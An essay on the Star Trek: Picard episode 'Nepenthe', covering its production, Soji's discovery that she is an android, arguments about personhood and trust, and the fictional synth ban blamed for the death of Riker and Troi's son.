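# "Nepenthe": the Star Trek: Picard episode in which an android learns what she is

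## The story so far and how the episode was made

"Nepenthe" is the seventh of ten episodes in the first season of *Star Trek: Picard*, an American science-fiction series on the streaming service CBS All Access. Samantha Humphrey and Michael Chabon wrote it, Doug Aarniokoski directed it, and the service released it on 5 March 2020. Its main character is Soji Asha, a young scientist who has always believed she is human. On a walk through the woods, she learns from a child that she is an android, and she doesn't know which of the people around her to believe. The couple who shelter her are grieving for their son, who died of a disease whose cure needed technology that their government had banned under the same law that forbids making androids.

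### Picard, Data and the ban

Star Trek began on television in 1966 and is set some centuries from now. The United Federation of Planets is a union of worlds that includes Earth, and Starfleet is the service that explores space and defends the union. Jean-Luc Picard (Patrick Stewart) commanded the Starfleet ship Enterprise in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which ran from 1987 to 1994 and led to four films. William Riker (Jonathan Frakes) was his second in command. Deanna Troi (Marina Sirtis) was the ship's counsellor, and her ability to sense what most other people feel matters in "Nepenthe". Riker and Troi married in the last of the films, *Star Trek: Nemesis* (2002).

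Data (Brent Spiner) served on the same ship. He was an android, stronger and quicker than any human, who spent the series trying to understand his crewmates and become more like them. In *Nemesis* he died saving Picard. The new series opens twenty years later, with Picard in his nineties, retired to the family vineyard and still dreaming of Data. Chabon, who ran the writing and production of the first season, and his fellow producer Akiva Goldsman felt that the film had cut Data's story short, and they planned to end the season with a proper farewell. They did not plan to resurrect him, and Spiner had asked them not to "un-kill" the character, Chabon recalled in an interview collected in TrekCore's *STAR TREK* (2020). In the finale Picard meets a surviving copy of Data's mind and, at Data's request, lets it end. *It's always life or death!* (2023), a review of a later episode, describes this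 as Data going "from mostly dead to all dead". Soji is therefore the closest Picard will come to getting Data back, which partly explains why he crosses the galaxy for a stranger.

He also has an older quarrel with the Federation. Fourteen years before the events of "Nepenthe", a star was about to explode and destroy Romulus, the home world of the Romulans, who are old rivals of the Federation. Picard was leading a Starfleet effort to evacuate them when the synthetics who worked in the shipyards on Mars attacked and wrecked the rescue fleet. "Synthetic", or "synth", is the series' word for any artificial being. Those on Mars were simple labour androids, much less advanced than Data. Starfleet gave up the rescue, and Picard resigned in protest.

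The Federation responded to the attack with the synth ban, which allowed scientists to study synthetic life in theory but not to create it. In practice, the ban also stopped the use of positronic matrices, the technology of Data's brain, and this is how it affected Riker and Troi. Nobody in "Nepenthe" who talks about the ban knows the real cause of the attack. Viewers learn in the next episode that the attack on Mars was arranged by Commodore Oh, an agent planted in Starfleet by the Zhat Vash, a secret Romulan group dedicated to preventing and destroying synthetic life. The Federation lifts the ban at the end of the season.

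Stewart helped come up with the idea of a frightened Federation. He found the world of *The Next Generation* too perfect and too protected, and wanted the new series to reflect the politics of Brexit and Donald Trump's election. In The Ready Room (2020), the official companion programme, a member of the creative team says the writers used the synths to discuss how societies marginalise some forms of life, and how those forms of life may then react.

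### Who made Soji, and what Narek did to her

Soji's maker is Bruce Maddox, a cyberneticist who in *The Next Generation* wanted to take Data apart to see how he worked, and lost the legal hearing over it. According to The Ready Room, Maddox smuggled one neuron out of his institute on the day of the ban. He settled on a remote world called Coppelius with Altan Inigo Soong, the son of the man who built Data, and they grew new androids by "fractal neuronic cloning", a process the speaker says "we made up". The androids come in pairs. Soji and her twin, Dahj, have flesh-and-blood bodies that pass for human.

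Maddox suspected that there was more to the ban than the Federation admitted. To find out, he sent Dahj to Earth and Soji to a captured Borg ship, but told neither of them. The Borg are a collective that seizes people, fits them with machinery and absorbs their minds. Soji worked as a doctor on the ship, a giant cube that its Romulan owners call the Artifact, helping former Borg recover. She is about three years old, but she and Dahj both had memories of a childhood and parents, and each could call a mother who was in fact a computer program. Each also had abilities she did not know about, which danger would switch on in what the series calls activation. Dahj activated when Zhat Vash assassins came for her in the first episode. She found her way to Picard, but a second group killed her in front of him.

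Metawitches' *Star Trek* (2020), a long fan recap, treats Maddox as the real villain of the season for sending Soji among enemies without telling her what she was. Data, by contrast, always knew what he was and what his missions were. Soji would have been safer and more useful if she had known she was a spy. In Maddox's defense, an agent who sincerely thinks she is human might give nothing away under questioning, but the Zhat Vash found both twins anyway.

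They sent Narek to Soji. His sister Narissa, who had organised the killing of Dahj, preferred force, but Narek wanted to learn where the other androids lived, and he thought Soji might know without realising it. He became her lover, promised to help her, and gradually led her to doubt her own past. In "The Impossible Box", the episode before "Nepenthe", he works out that her recurring nightmare is a real memory of the place where Maddox made her. He talks her through a Romulan meditation until she sees two red moons in a stormy sky through the skylight of a laboratory. Once he has this clue, he tells her that she is not real and leaves her to die of radiation. The danger activates her, and she breaks out and immediately meets Picard, who has come to rescue her.

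Metawitches calls the affair sexual assault, arguing that Soji could not properly consent because Narek knew what she was and meant her harm while she knew nothing. It also suggests that Maddox may have programmed her to seek out someone like Narek, but this is a guess. The argument about consent relies only on what happens on screen, and it is enough to explain Soji's state when she reaches Nepenthe. Picard has done little to improve that state, since he has told her that he knew her father but not yet who her father was.

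### The three strands of "Nepenthe"

Picard and Soji escape from the cube through a Borg transport device and arrive on the planet Nepenthe, where a girl in face paint points an arrow at Picard. She is Kestra, the daughter of Riker and Troi. On the way to the house she asks who Soji's father was. Picard says it was Data, Kestra concludes that Soji must be an android, and Soji, who had hoped she wasn't, decides that this is another trick. Riker raises the defensive shields round his house. He notices Soji tilting her head as Data used to, and guesses her connection to him. Troi cannot sense Soji's feelings, but gets her to talk in the vegetable garden, where Soji eats her first fresh tomato and Troi explains how her son Thad died. When Picard jokes that the whole household is part of a plot, Soji shoves him, and Troi takes Soji's side. At dinner Soji describes the two red moons, and Kestra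 messages an old spacefaring neighbour, who identifies the planet. Before Soji and Picard leave, as the official *Recap* on StarTrek.com notes, Kestra tells Soji that she and Picard, who has lost Data, could choose to belong to each other.

The second storyline follows La Sirena, the hired ship that brought Picard to the cube. Its captain, Rios, is aboard with Raffi, Picard's former first officer, and Agnes Jurati, an expert on synths. The episode opens three weeks earlier, when Commodore Oh forces Jurati to see a telepathic vision of what will happen if synthetic life survives. Jurati agrees to travel with Picard as a spy and swallows a tracking device. She has since killed Maddox, her former lover, in the ship's sickbay. Now Narek is using the tracker to follow La Sirena to Soji. Jurati begs the others to go home, then hears Rios say he suspects Raffi of being the leak. She injects herself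 with a poison that disables the tracker and puts her in a coma, and the ship reaches Nepenthe without being followed.

On the Borg cube, Narissa asks Hugh where Soji has gone. Hugh, a former Borg, runs the recovery project and helped the pair escape. A treaty protects him as a Federation citizen, so she has her guards shoot the former Borg in his care in front of him. He tells her nothing. Elnor, a young Romulan swordsman who had joined Picard's crew, stays behind to help Hugh, and the two plan to seize the cube. Narissa overhears them, declares the treaty broken, and kills Hugh during her fight with Elnor. Elnor hides and signals Seven of Nine, another former Borg, for help. Chabon later defended killing a character fans had known since 1992. In the TrekCore collection, he says Hugh's death "felt meaningful" because Hugh died helping other former Borg, as he had done all his adult life.

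### The title

The name "Nepenthe" comes from the *Odyssey*. In the fourth book, Telemachus visits Menelaus and Helen, hoping for news of his father Odysseus, and the company weeps over the friends they lost at Troy. Helen slips a drug, nepenthe, into the wine. The Greek word means roughly "no grief", and Homer writes that whoever drinks it will shed no tear that day, even if he sees his brother or his son killed in front of him.

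In the episode, Troi explains the planet's name as a word for healing. The name fits because her family came hoping that the planet's restorative soil would help Thad. Reel World Theology's *Nepenthe* points out that it also contrasts with how the family lives, since the drug Helen served in Homer makes people forget, while this household is devoted to remembering. They keep Thad's room as he left it and speak the languages he invented, and Kestra, who never met Data, can tell Soji all about him. The contrast seems right, but the scene in Homer is an even closer match to the episode than the drug is. In both, a child who never knew their father comes to the table of the father's old comrades and hears stories about him. It is unclear whether Humphrey and Chabon had that scene in mind.

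Metawitches also connects the title to *Nepenthes*, the genus of tropical pitcher plants, which lure insects with nectar and drown them, much as Narek lured Soji. The comparison fits the earlier episodes better than this one, in which the kindness Soji is offered is genuine.

### Writing, casting and props

Chabon was a Pulitzer-winning novelist and lifelong Star Trek fan, but new to television. Stewart had thought he was finished with Picard, and asked the producers to put their ideas on paper. Chabon wrote the long document Stewart received, as the two recall in the Los Angeles Times interview *How novelist Michael Chabon lured Patrick Stewart back to the 'Star Trek'*. The writers had worked out the stories of eight episodes by December 2018 and finished all the scripts by August 2019, when filming was already under way in California. Chabon rewrote most of the other writers' scripts to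 keep the tone consistent. He shares the credit for "Nepenthe" with Humphrey, and it is hard to tell from outside who wrote which lines.

Riker and Troi were not part of the original plan. In CBS's *"The Ready Room" Breaks Down Star Trek* (2020), Spiner recalls Stewart telling his old colleagues over dinner, "It is called Picard and you will not be in it." The producers did not want to bring people back merely because they had been in the old series. They added the couple halfway through the season, once they had a story that needed them. By this point in the plot, Picard needed somewhere to hide and someone to contradict him. Keith DeCandido observes in Reactor's *Baby Steps* (2020) that everyone on Picard's new crew is his employee, subordinate, sworn protector or recent acquaintance, while Riker and Troi have known him for decades and can tell him when he is behaving badly. When Picard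 arrives at their house, he admits that he is in over his head, something Frakes told CBS the character would never have done in *The Next Generation*.

Frakes had asked to work on the series as a director, and had just finished directing Stewart in the fourth and fifth episodes when he was asked to act. He had not acted for about ten years. In *Jonathan Frakes and Marina Sirtis Discuss Returning to Their Iconic Roles*, he told Harris he was afraid his friends would "bury" him, as Sirtis had come straight from a leading part on the London stage. Chabon gave him the script early, and the two went through Riker's dialogue word by word. Frakes says in SYFY WIRE's *Jonathan Frakes on Riker's comeback, directing Picard, and Discovery's bright future* that he changed the rhythm of the lines but not the story. He and Sirtis had believed for thirty years that their characters belonged together, even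 when the writers dropped the romance for long stretches, so the couple's house, garden and daughter felt to them like a vindication.

The producers told Isa Briones, who plays Soji and Dahj, not to imitate Data. Soji has to pass for human, so Briones was to be herself, a young woman working out who she was, with occasional small reminders of Data. The main one is the head tilt that gives Soji away to Riker. Spiner told CBS that the gesture was Briones's own decision, but Briones says in The Ready Room that the scripts explicitly called for it. She recalls being so nervous before her first real attempt, in the fourth episode, that she asked for help from the director, Frakes, who also plays Riker. They tried it several ways until she heard a shout of "Perfect!" from his tent. Her account is first-hand and more detailed, and she and Spiner agree that he did not coach her.

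Thad is dead before the story starts, and no actor plays him. The audience knows him from photographs, his bedroom and what his family says about him. The prop department designed the room to show his character. Thad loved maps and imaginary worlds, so the designers drew him a set of fantasy maps with their own languages, peoples and mythical beasts. He made bows and arrows, and his little sister Kestra tagged along, which is why she hunts with a bow. A photograph shows Picard with Thad as a baby aboard Riker's later ship, the Titan. Some of these details also matter to the plot. Kestra wears the face paint of the Viveen, wild girls of the woods whom Thad invented, and he wrote a 300-page dictionary of their language. Soji reads it in two minutes and comes out of the house speaking the language with Kestra, a few moments before Riker sees her tilt her head.

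## Soji's discovery: what is real, who is a person and whom to trust

Kestra is the first person on Nepenthe to ask for Soji's trust. On the walk to the house, she explains her costume, her old compass and her bow, then asks whether Soji believes her so far. Soji asks if she has told any lies yet, and Kestra says only the costume is one. She adds that her arrows are real, but that she is a pacifist and would never shoot a person. Soji accepts this. Kestra then undoes her progress by asking Picard who Soji's father was and using the word "android".

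Picard starts to say how hard this must be, but Soji interrupts. Metawitches quotes her as saying, "My dreams, my body, my parents, my sister, all of it was fake." Picard tells her that her sister, Dahj, was real but is dead, murdered by the people who nearly killed Soji. Soji has no reason to believe him. "None of this is real," she answers, and tells him to get on with "the mind game". Women at Warp's *Picard Recap* has the same words. At the house, Picard introduces her as Dr Soji Asha, and she says she is just Soji. TV Obsessive takes this to mean that she no longer has any reason to think she is a doctor.

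Soji also knows how the law treats synths. Metawitches points out that she has lived under the synth ban and seen how people hate the former Borg, and that Picard has now brought her into the Federation, where making her was a crime.

Kestra keeps asking questions while Soji showers and afterwards in the bedroom. Unlike Data, Soji doesn't play the violin, but she likes Sherlock Holmes, as he did. She can run very fast, jump very high and bend steel. She has blood, spit and mucus, though Data had no mucus. Soji says that until she heard the word "android" she was "still clinging to the idea that I was human", and her eyes fill with tears. Kestra tells her she is amazing, partly for the mucus and partly because Soji is three years old, "so I get to be the boss of you". Kestra is delighted by what Soji is, while the adults treat it as a secret or an injury.

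### Three meanings of "real"

Soji's outburst on the path contains an argument:

1. Somebody manufactured my memories, my family and my body.
2. Nothing that somebody has manufactured is real.
3. So I am not real.

The first premise is mostly true. The second is a problem because the characters use "real" in at least three ways. A tomato is real if it grew naturally on a vine. A person is real if she is someone with experiences of her own. A situation is real if nobody has staged it.

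When Soji says that none of this is real, she means that the woods and the child are a deception. She has only ever eaten food from a replicator (the machine that assembles meals on starships), so when she bites into a tomato in the garden and says that real is "so much better", she means natural. When Picard says that Dahj was real, he means that she was a person, which is what Narek denied about Soji when he left her to die. Picard can't mean it in either of Soji's senses, because Dahj was as artificial as Soji and had the same kind of invented past.

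If "real" means natural, the second premise is true by definition, and the conclusion is only that Soji did not come about naturally, which is harmless. If "real" means being someone, the conclusion is terrible, but nothing supports the premise, since how a thing came to exist need not settle whether it has experiences. Soji is grieving over this second conclusion, though she has proved only the first.

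Kestra's arrows are a small example of how something made can still be real, since they would hurt anyone they hit. Her dead brother Thad invented twelve languages, which are a better example because people can talk in them. One is Pahplah, in which butterflies speak by beating their wings. Soji and Kestra chat in Viverna, Reactor's name for the language of the Viveen, and Troi uses another, Harpanthi, to send Kestra indoors.

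The Escapist goes further and treats Thad as a mirror of Soji. He was born on a starship and had no home planet, so he invented one, Ardani, which gave him somewhere to belong. The Escapist asks why it should matter that Soji's memories are false if Ardani was real enough for Thad. One reason is that Thad knew he was inventing. Another is that a memory is supposed to record something that happened, so an invented childhood is fake in a way that an invented language is not. Soji can still keep the life she has led since Maddox made her, including the help she gave patients on the Borg cube, but that is much less than she thought she had.

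In response to the tomato, Troi tells Soji how Thad died and concludes, "Real isn't always better." The reply is kind but limited, because Troi disputes the value of being natural without telling Soji that she is natural, or that she is a person. Her example doesn't involve a synthetic person either, since the ban denied Thad what was in effect medical equipment. Soji fears that she is a thing, so hearing that things can be useful may not comfort her much.

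Troi explains her view more fully to Picard after Soji storms off. She tells him that Soji has suffered manipulation and torture and that "her very consciousness has been violated", which implies that Soji has a consciousness. Troi's empathic sense picks up nothing from Soji, so she is relying on Soji's face and history, as people without her gift always have to.

### Data's hearing

*The Next Generation* had dealt with Soji's second premise in "The Measure of a Man", first broadcast in February 1989, in which Maddox loses the hearing over Data. Riker has to argue the case against Data, his friend, though he doesn't believe in it. DeCandido recounts that Riker has Data bend a steel bar, removes his forearm and finally switches him off. In the speech that TV Tropes quotes, Riker tells the court that Data's hardware was "built by a man". In "Nepenthe", broadcast thirty-one years later, Riker's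 daughter asks Soji whether she can bend steel, and thinks it's wonderful that she can.

Picard, defending Data, shows the court what Data packed when he expected to leave the ship, including a book from Picard and a recording of a dead crewmate who had been Data's lover. He also argues that parents build their children too, out of their own DNA, and nobody concludes that children are property. Then he questions Maddox, who calls Data "a piece of outstanding engineering and programming", according to the transcript Entropia posted in *Data and the Nature of Sentience*. Maddox says that sentience requires intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Picard establishes the first two, leaves the court with a question about the third, and asks what it would mean to build thousands of Datas and own them. DeCandido's account gets this right, while The Companion, a science-fiction site, is less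 accurate in crediting Picard with proving all three.

The judge, Phillipa Louvois, leaves open whether Data is conscious and rules that he must be free to explore the question himself. Great Books Guy (2024) notes that Maddox stops calling Data "it" and says "he".

Picard arrives on Nepenthe with a good reply to Soji's argument, one that helped him win a case, but he never uses it. It might not have helped her. Data always knew what he was and wanted to know what rights he had, but Soji no longer knows who she is, and a ruling that she may choose for herself would not change that.

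Maddox also uses "sentience" to cover things that philosophers separate. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) use the word for the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, and distinguish it from personhood. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, they count as a person anyone who has a sense of justice and a conception of the good that they can pursue, and they argue that neither capacity requires sentience. On their account, Soji's personhood doesn't depend on whether she feels anything when she cries. She regards what Narek did as a wrong, and by dinner she has decided to look for her home, which is at least evidence of both capacities. The philosopher Peter Singer instead grounds moral standing in the capacity to suffer, a test that The Conversation's *If a robot is conscious, is it OK to turn it off?* considers for Data. Soji seems to pass this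 test easily, but Data would have struggled because he had no emotions at the time of his hearing.

### Juliana and the case for silence

"Inheritance", from the last season of *The Next Generation*, is closer to Soji's situation. Data meets Juliana, the former wife of his creator, Noonian Soong. When she jumps from a cliff during an escape, the landing tears off her arm, and the crew discover that she is an android. Soong had built her when the human Juliana was dying and given her his wife's memories. She doesn't know this, and in a holographic message Soong begs Data not to tell her.

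Dr Crusher, the ship's physician, thinks Juliana should know the truth. According to TrekToday's *Retro Review*, Troi warns that it may devastate her. In TrekCore's synopsis, Troi encourages Data to let Juliana live out her life as a human. Data keeps the secret and tells Juliana only how much Soong loved her. TrekToday's reviewer loves everything about the episode except this ending.

Troi, who once advised against telling Juliana what she was, is now sitting in a garden with Soji, who has learned what she is. The earlier advice was reasonable, because nobody was hunting Juliana and Juliana's memories came from a life that a woman had actually led. Soji's childhood memories came from no one's life, and she nearly died because Narek knew what she was and she did not. When Picard refuses to explain his troubles for the family's own protection, Riker, at the pizza oven, makes the general point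 that it would be great "if ignorance of danger was all it took to keep it away".

Hiding from an android what she is also makes sense only if the news is bad. Eruditorum Press' *What Are We?* asks whether Juliana, who had experience in cybernetics and had android children, would have minded learning that she was an android. Kestra clearly thinks there is nothing to mind. Some of Soji's pain probably comes from living in a society that outlaws her kind, but she would still have lost her parents in a friendlier one.

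### Does a person need a human body?

Rebecca Rosen, in an essay for the health-humanities site Synapsis, thinks the series is less generous to synthetic people than it appears. She argues that its creators tie personhood to biology and a human-looking body, even though the series seems to ask whether consciousness or anatomy makes a person. She draws her evidence from the whole season. An android who resembles Data lies in pieces in a drawer. In the sixth episode, Soji sees herself as a disassembled mannequin and says "I'm a doll". The advanced synthetics of the finale are faceless and serpentine, and Rosen thinks Soji turns away from them partly because she recognises nothing of herself in them. Picard accepts Soji as the child of a friend, in human form.

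Some scenes in "Nepenthe" support this, because the characters appeal to Soji's anatomy or ancestry. Kestra includes spit and mucus among Soji's marvels and attributes them to Data's wish to be more human. Riker says the "kid's got Data in her DNA". When Soji asks at dinner why Picard wants to help, the first reason he gives is that she came from a dear friend.

On the other hand, the family loves Data himself, who had white skin and yellow eyes and could not have passed for human. Riker recognises Soji as Data's child by her head tilt, which is among the least human things she does. Rosen calls the gesture "the hallmark of probing synthetic thought". She also has a better answer to Soji's argument than anyone gives Soji on Nepenthe. The mannequin in the vision has open, focused eyes, and Rosen reasons that a being who can witness and assess its own creation must be a person. This wouldn't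 convince a sceptic, who could say that a machine might produce the same words without being conscious. But Soji isn't in the sceptic's position, because if she is horrified at the thought of being nobody, there must be someone who feels that horror.

Rosen seems right about the season and half right about this episode. But Humphrey and Chabon never try the hard case, in which the stranger who arrives has no face.

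In the finale, Picard dies and his friends transfer his consciousness into an android body. By the argument Soji made on the forest path, he should no longer be real. Everyone still treats him as Picard, which contradicts her second premise. Rosen could reply that the new body looks just like the old one, and that its makers gave it no special strength and roughly the lifespan he would otherwise have had. Data explains his own wish to die in similar terms, in a line that TV Tropes records: "A butterfly that lives forever... is really not a butterfly at all." Unlike Soji, Picard is told what he is as soon as he wakes up, by the people around him.

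### Why kindness makes Soji more suspicious

In the garden, Soji tells Troi that she believed she loved Narek, that their relationship was all a mind game, and that Troi's kindness makes her trust Troi less. Her distrust is reasonable given what she knows. Kindness is evidence of friendship only if friends are kinder than deceivers. Friends get tired and cross, but Narek, the deceiver Soji knows best, was attentive for weeks because he wanted something.

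To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Soji thinks a stranger is equally likely to be a friend or a deceiver, and that deceivers are kind 95% of the time and friends 80%. Of 100 friends, 80 will be kind to her, and of 100 deceivers, 95 will. A kind act therefore lowers the chance that the stranger is a friend from 50% to 80 out of 175, or about 46%. Ten kind acts in a row, if she counts each as separate evidence, lower it to about 15%.

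Riker and Troi say Picard is a good man, but Soji can't rely on their word. She has only just met them, as Gizmodo Australia observes, and if there is a plot, they are part of it.

Picard overhears Soji in the garden and sarcastically agrees that it must all be a plot. He blocks her way when she tries to leave, and she shoves him into Riker. Picard finds the idea absurd because he has known these people for decades. He is wrong to expect Soji to trust them as he does, when she has just escaped a more elaborate plot than the one he is mocking. Metawitches suspects that he also expected her to trust him on sight, as Dahj had. TV Obsessive thinks Dahj's sudden change was easier to bear than the slow collapse of everything Soji believed.

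Troi tells Picard he had it coming. She calls Soji's capacity to trust "a flaw in her programming", a line that Doux Reviews' *Star Trek Picard* (2020) lists among the episode's best quotes. This is a strange thing for Soji's defender to say, but Troi is presumably describing how Soji sees it, because trusting someone almost killed her.

Riker has already talked to Picard at the pizza oven, where he guesses most of the story unaided. He calls Picard's secrecy "classic Picard arrogance", because Picard always decides who gets to know what. Riker says that won't work with a teenager, and he isn't sure Picard is up to dealing with one. "Perhaps I'm not," says Picard. He has handled Soji's secrets badly, letting out her father's identity while answering a child's question and her sister's death in the middle of an apology. Troi advises him to be himself, "compassionate, patient and curious",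 as StarTrek.com quotes it, and Picard adds "useful" to the list.

### Dinner and the compass

Troi suggests that Picard pretend the dinner table is his ready room, the captain's office on the Enterprise, and he does better there. Soji wants to go home but won't tell him what Narek learned from her. Picard says that Dahj, once activated, could tell from his heart rate and pupils that he was telling the truth. Soji asks why he wants to help. He says that he was Data's friend, and that he had been haunted and just passing time but now has a mission. Soji tells them about the two red moons.

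Metawitches objects that this should not have reassured her, because Narek had made her his mission too, and the dinner table looks like the room where he drew out her dream. Gizmodo Australia agrees that an old man's need for a purpose is no reason for Soji to trust him, and Picard's speech is indeed very weak evidence of goodwill.

Soji has better reasons to talk. Picard has just reminded her that she may be able to detect lies, a test that doesn't depend on how nice anyone is, and a deceiver would have been wise not to mention it. Picard's artificial heart means his pulse may not reveal much, though his pupils might. She also has little left to protect by keeping the secret, since Narek already knows about the moons and tried to kill her as soon as he found out. If Picard is working for the Romulans, telling him does little further harm. If he is honest, he may get her home before Narek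 arrives. Even at 46%, that is a good bet. The scene plays as a change of heart, and Humphrey and Chabon may not have had this reasoning in mind, but her decision makes sense even without the warm feelings.

Gizmodo Australia credits Kestra, who never asks Soji to trust her because of who she is. She asks Soji about violins and mucus, subjects that would be of no use to a spy. When Soji describes the moons, Kestra is happy for her and says, "You have a homeworld." Soji repeats it and adds, "My Ardani." Ardani is a dead boy's name for a planet he made up, and Soji is using it for a real one.

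Before they part, Kestra says that her parents got her through Thad's death, and that Soji has Captain Picard. Soji says she doesn't have him, and Kestra replies that she could if she wanted to. Soji says she'll think about it.

Kestra gives Soji the broken compass as a parting gift and tells her, "You just have to pretend that it works." Gizmodo Australia reads this as a reminder that Soji doesn't have to trust Picard fully yet, as long as she believes there is a truth to find. The advice also applies to Picard. Soji can't make herself believe in him, but she can travel with him as if she did and see where they end up.

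## The son's death and the case for and against the ban

Troi tells Soji about Thad in the vegetable garden, but the audience has been learning about him since she hesitated at his bedroom door. Earl Green, who writes an online episode guide, dates Thad's birth to about 2381, four years before the ban. Picard remembers him as a small boy who already spoke a language he had made up. While living on starships, Thad invented a homeworld and named it Ardani, which means "home".

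Then he caught mendaxic neurosclerosis, a rare disease caused by a silicon-based virus. His parents left Starfleet's active service and took him to Nepenthe for its restorative soil. According to Metawitches, the planet became the homeworld he had wanted, but it didn't cure him. Doctors knew of a cure, which involved growing his infected cells in an active positronic matrix. By then there were no active matrices, and the ban prevented anyone from developing new ones.

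Troi never says how old Thad was when he died, but the props give a rough idea. Hillebrand and Schneider went through the episode shot by shot for *Observations in PIC* and could just make out the year 2393 on his archery trophy and 2395 on a music festival poster. Thad would have turned eighteen in 2399, the week before Picard arrives. So he was probably well enough to win an archery contest at twelve and still alive at about fourteen. The ban would then have been eight to ten years old by the time he needed the cure.

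### How the family grieves

Troi tells Picard that they are fine, and that Kestra "still aches" for her brother but a little less each day. Picard sees that this must be hard to watch in a different way, and Troi tears up. When she admits that she couldn't bear anything happening to Kestra and isn't as brave as she used to be, Picard replies that she is getting wiser.

Kestra keeps Thad's games going. Hillebrand and Schneider found a map of Ardani in her room, and a painting of the family that includes her brother. Riker talks about Thad least, mentioning the soil that brought them to the planet and leaving the rest to his wife. The two do exchange a sad look when Soji calls her own planet "my Ardani". Otherwise he cooks, listens to jazz and looks content on his dock by the lake.

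"Surrender", a third-season episode from April 2023, makes that contentment look less secure. Riker has spent time away from his family, and he and Troi argue about why he left while they are prisoners on an enemy ship. In StarTrek.com's *Recap*, Riker says he was numb and needed to feel his grief, which Troi had dulled with her empathic powers because she couldn't stand to see it take him over. He thought she was erasing his last connection to their son. She says she was trying to help him carry the grief, and blames herself for forgetting that "you can't skip to the end of healing".

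DeCandido's *Consequences that Haven't Happened Yet* (2023) adds a less selfless motive. Troi, an empath, feels her husband's grief as well as her own, so numbing Riker also helped her. The couple also discover they both hate living on Nepenthe. They went there for Thad and, DeCandido writes, stayed out of inertia. Troi misses the city, her lattes and being around people.

One reader of DeCandido's review objected that Troi had never had this power before. Another admired the echo of "Dark Page", the *Next Generation* episode in which Troi learns that she had an older sister, Kestra, whose death their mother had kept from her. Troi also did to Riker roughly what Helen's drug did to her guests in the *Odyssey*. Humphrey and Chabon can't have planned this parallel, because Matt Okumura wrote "Surrender" three years later, but it fits their episode well enough, since Troi's "We're fine, really"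 was never very convincing.

### Did the ban kill Thad?

Troi draws only a small moral from the story, that real isn't always better. But viewers are likely to take a larger argument from it:

1. Thad's cure needed a working positronic matrix.
2. Because of the ban, his doctors couldn't get one.
3. Without the ban, they could have got one in time.
4. So the ban cost Thad his life.

The only evidence that no other treatment would have worked is Troi's word, though she had every reason to look for one. A reader of Zack Handlen's A.V. Club review, *The best Star Trek*, asked why the family didn't go to the planet in the film *Star Trek: Insurrection* (1998), whose radiation heals people. Riker and Troi had both been there. The radiation may rejuvenate the body without killing viruses, but the healing soil on Nepenthe wasn't an obvious treatment either.

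Metawitches doubts that the ban would have stopped such well-connected parents, who might have found someone to build an illegal matrix. The question is a good one, because Maddox and Soong were making androids on Coppelius in those years and probably had working ones before Thad died. But the ban gave anyone who had a matrix a strong reason to hide it, so Riker and Troi had no way of knowing about them. Writing in 2020, Metawitches also wondered whether Thad was alive and in hiding, which "Surrender" rules out.

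The claim that a matrix would have been available without the ban needs the most support because it is counterfactual. DeCandido writes in Reactor that the disease was curable before the ban, which suggests that doctors once had matrices. Hillebrand and Schneider also recall "Life Support", an episode of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* in which a doctor keeps a dying priest alive by replacing half his brain with a positronic matrix. Maddox, a fugitive with one smuggled neuron and one main partner, built Soji within about eleven years of the ban. Researchers working openly, with money and staff, might well have been faster.

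On the other hand, Data had one of the very few advanced positronic brains ever built, and he died six years before the ban. By the time of the ban, Maddox had wanted to make more androids like him for some twenty years and hadn't managed it. The synths on Mars were much simpler, and nobody says whether their brains would have been good enough. The premise is plausible, but Troi only asserts it in "Nepenthe", and most of the support for it comes from outside the episode.

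Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the ban led to Thad's death. A law against keeping dangerous viruses in laboratories might delay a vaccine, and someone might die waiting for it. That death would count against the law, but we couldn't call the law a mistake without knowing how many people it had saved. Thad's death counts against the ban in the same way, as do the deaths of any other patients who needed a matrix. To judge the ban, we still need to know how much harm it was preventing.

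### Is the disease too convenient?

Handlen calls the disease a "forced, clumsy" way to move the audience and connect the family to the main plot. DeCandido thinks the telling is "beautifully done" but that the tragedy "feels constructed", because it repeats Troi's loss of her sister and gives the couple an excuse not to join Picard's mission. One of DeCandido's readers, the Star Trek novelist Christopher L. Bennett, objects to the biology. He argues that Thad's body would contain only traces of silicon for a silicon-based virus to infect, and that it's hard to see why an illness of living tissue would be connected to an android's brain.

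Hillebrand and Schneider partly defend the disease, pointing out that the crew in *Star Trek: Enterprise* had already met a silicon-based virus in "Observer Effect" and that "Life Support" had established medical uses for positronic technology. This makes the disease consistent with earlier Star Trek but doesn't answer Bennett's objection, since the earlier virus has the same problem. The disease's name also sounds contrived, because *mendax* is Latin for "lying" and the episode is about deception, though the writers may not have intended the connection.

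DeCandido's explanation doesn't account for the strangest part of the illness, its positronic cure. Any fatal disease would have kept Riker and Troi at home. According to Gizmodo Australia, they stay because Kestra has already lost a brother and could lose her parents, which would be just as true if Thad had died of an ordinary illness. The positronic cure is there to give the ban a human victim, since the ban has so far mostly hurt synths and the scientists who work on them.

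Humphrey and Chabon chose a disease whose only cure was the one thing the Federation had outlawed. The case is contrived, but so are thought experiments like the trolley problem, and that alone is no reason to reject it. Thad's death shows that such a ban could kill someone, though it doesn't show how often that would happen.

### The case for the ban

Viewers later learn more about the attack on Mars, but at the time the Federation knew only that labour androids had suddenly turned on the people they worked for, and nobody could explain why. When aircraft of one type start crashing for no known reason, regulators ground the whole fleet because they can't tell which planes have the fault. The synth ban was a similar precaution. It made sense to include androids like Data because they were far more capable than the ones on Mars and could do more damage if they had the same fault. The Romulans,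 who lost their rescue fleet in the attack, would have understood the decision.

Commodore Oh has a bigger danger in mind, and in the opening scene she forces a vision of it on Agnes Jurati through a mind meld, the Vulcan technique for joining two minds. The vision lasts about two seconds on screen, by Women at Warp's count. Hooded women collapse in a stone circle, one clawing at her face, and another shoots herself in the head. Between these shots, cities burn and planets explode. Hillebrand and Schneider think all the planets are meant to be Earth, and they recognise some of the footage from *Star Trek: Discovery*. Jurati vomits, then asks what Oh needs her to do.

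On the Borg cube, Narissa tells Hugh that by helping Soji escape he may have doomed "a trillion souls". Even if the chance of that were only one in a million, the expected loss would be a million lives, probably far more than a rare disease would take. Someone who wished synths well could support the ban for this reason.

But the same calculation could justify almost anything. It helps persuade Jurati to murder Maddox, and it lets Narissa feel entitled to shoot a line of helpless people. The Federation's law was much milder, since it banned making synths but didn't require anyone to hunt them down.

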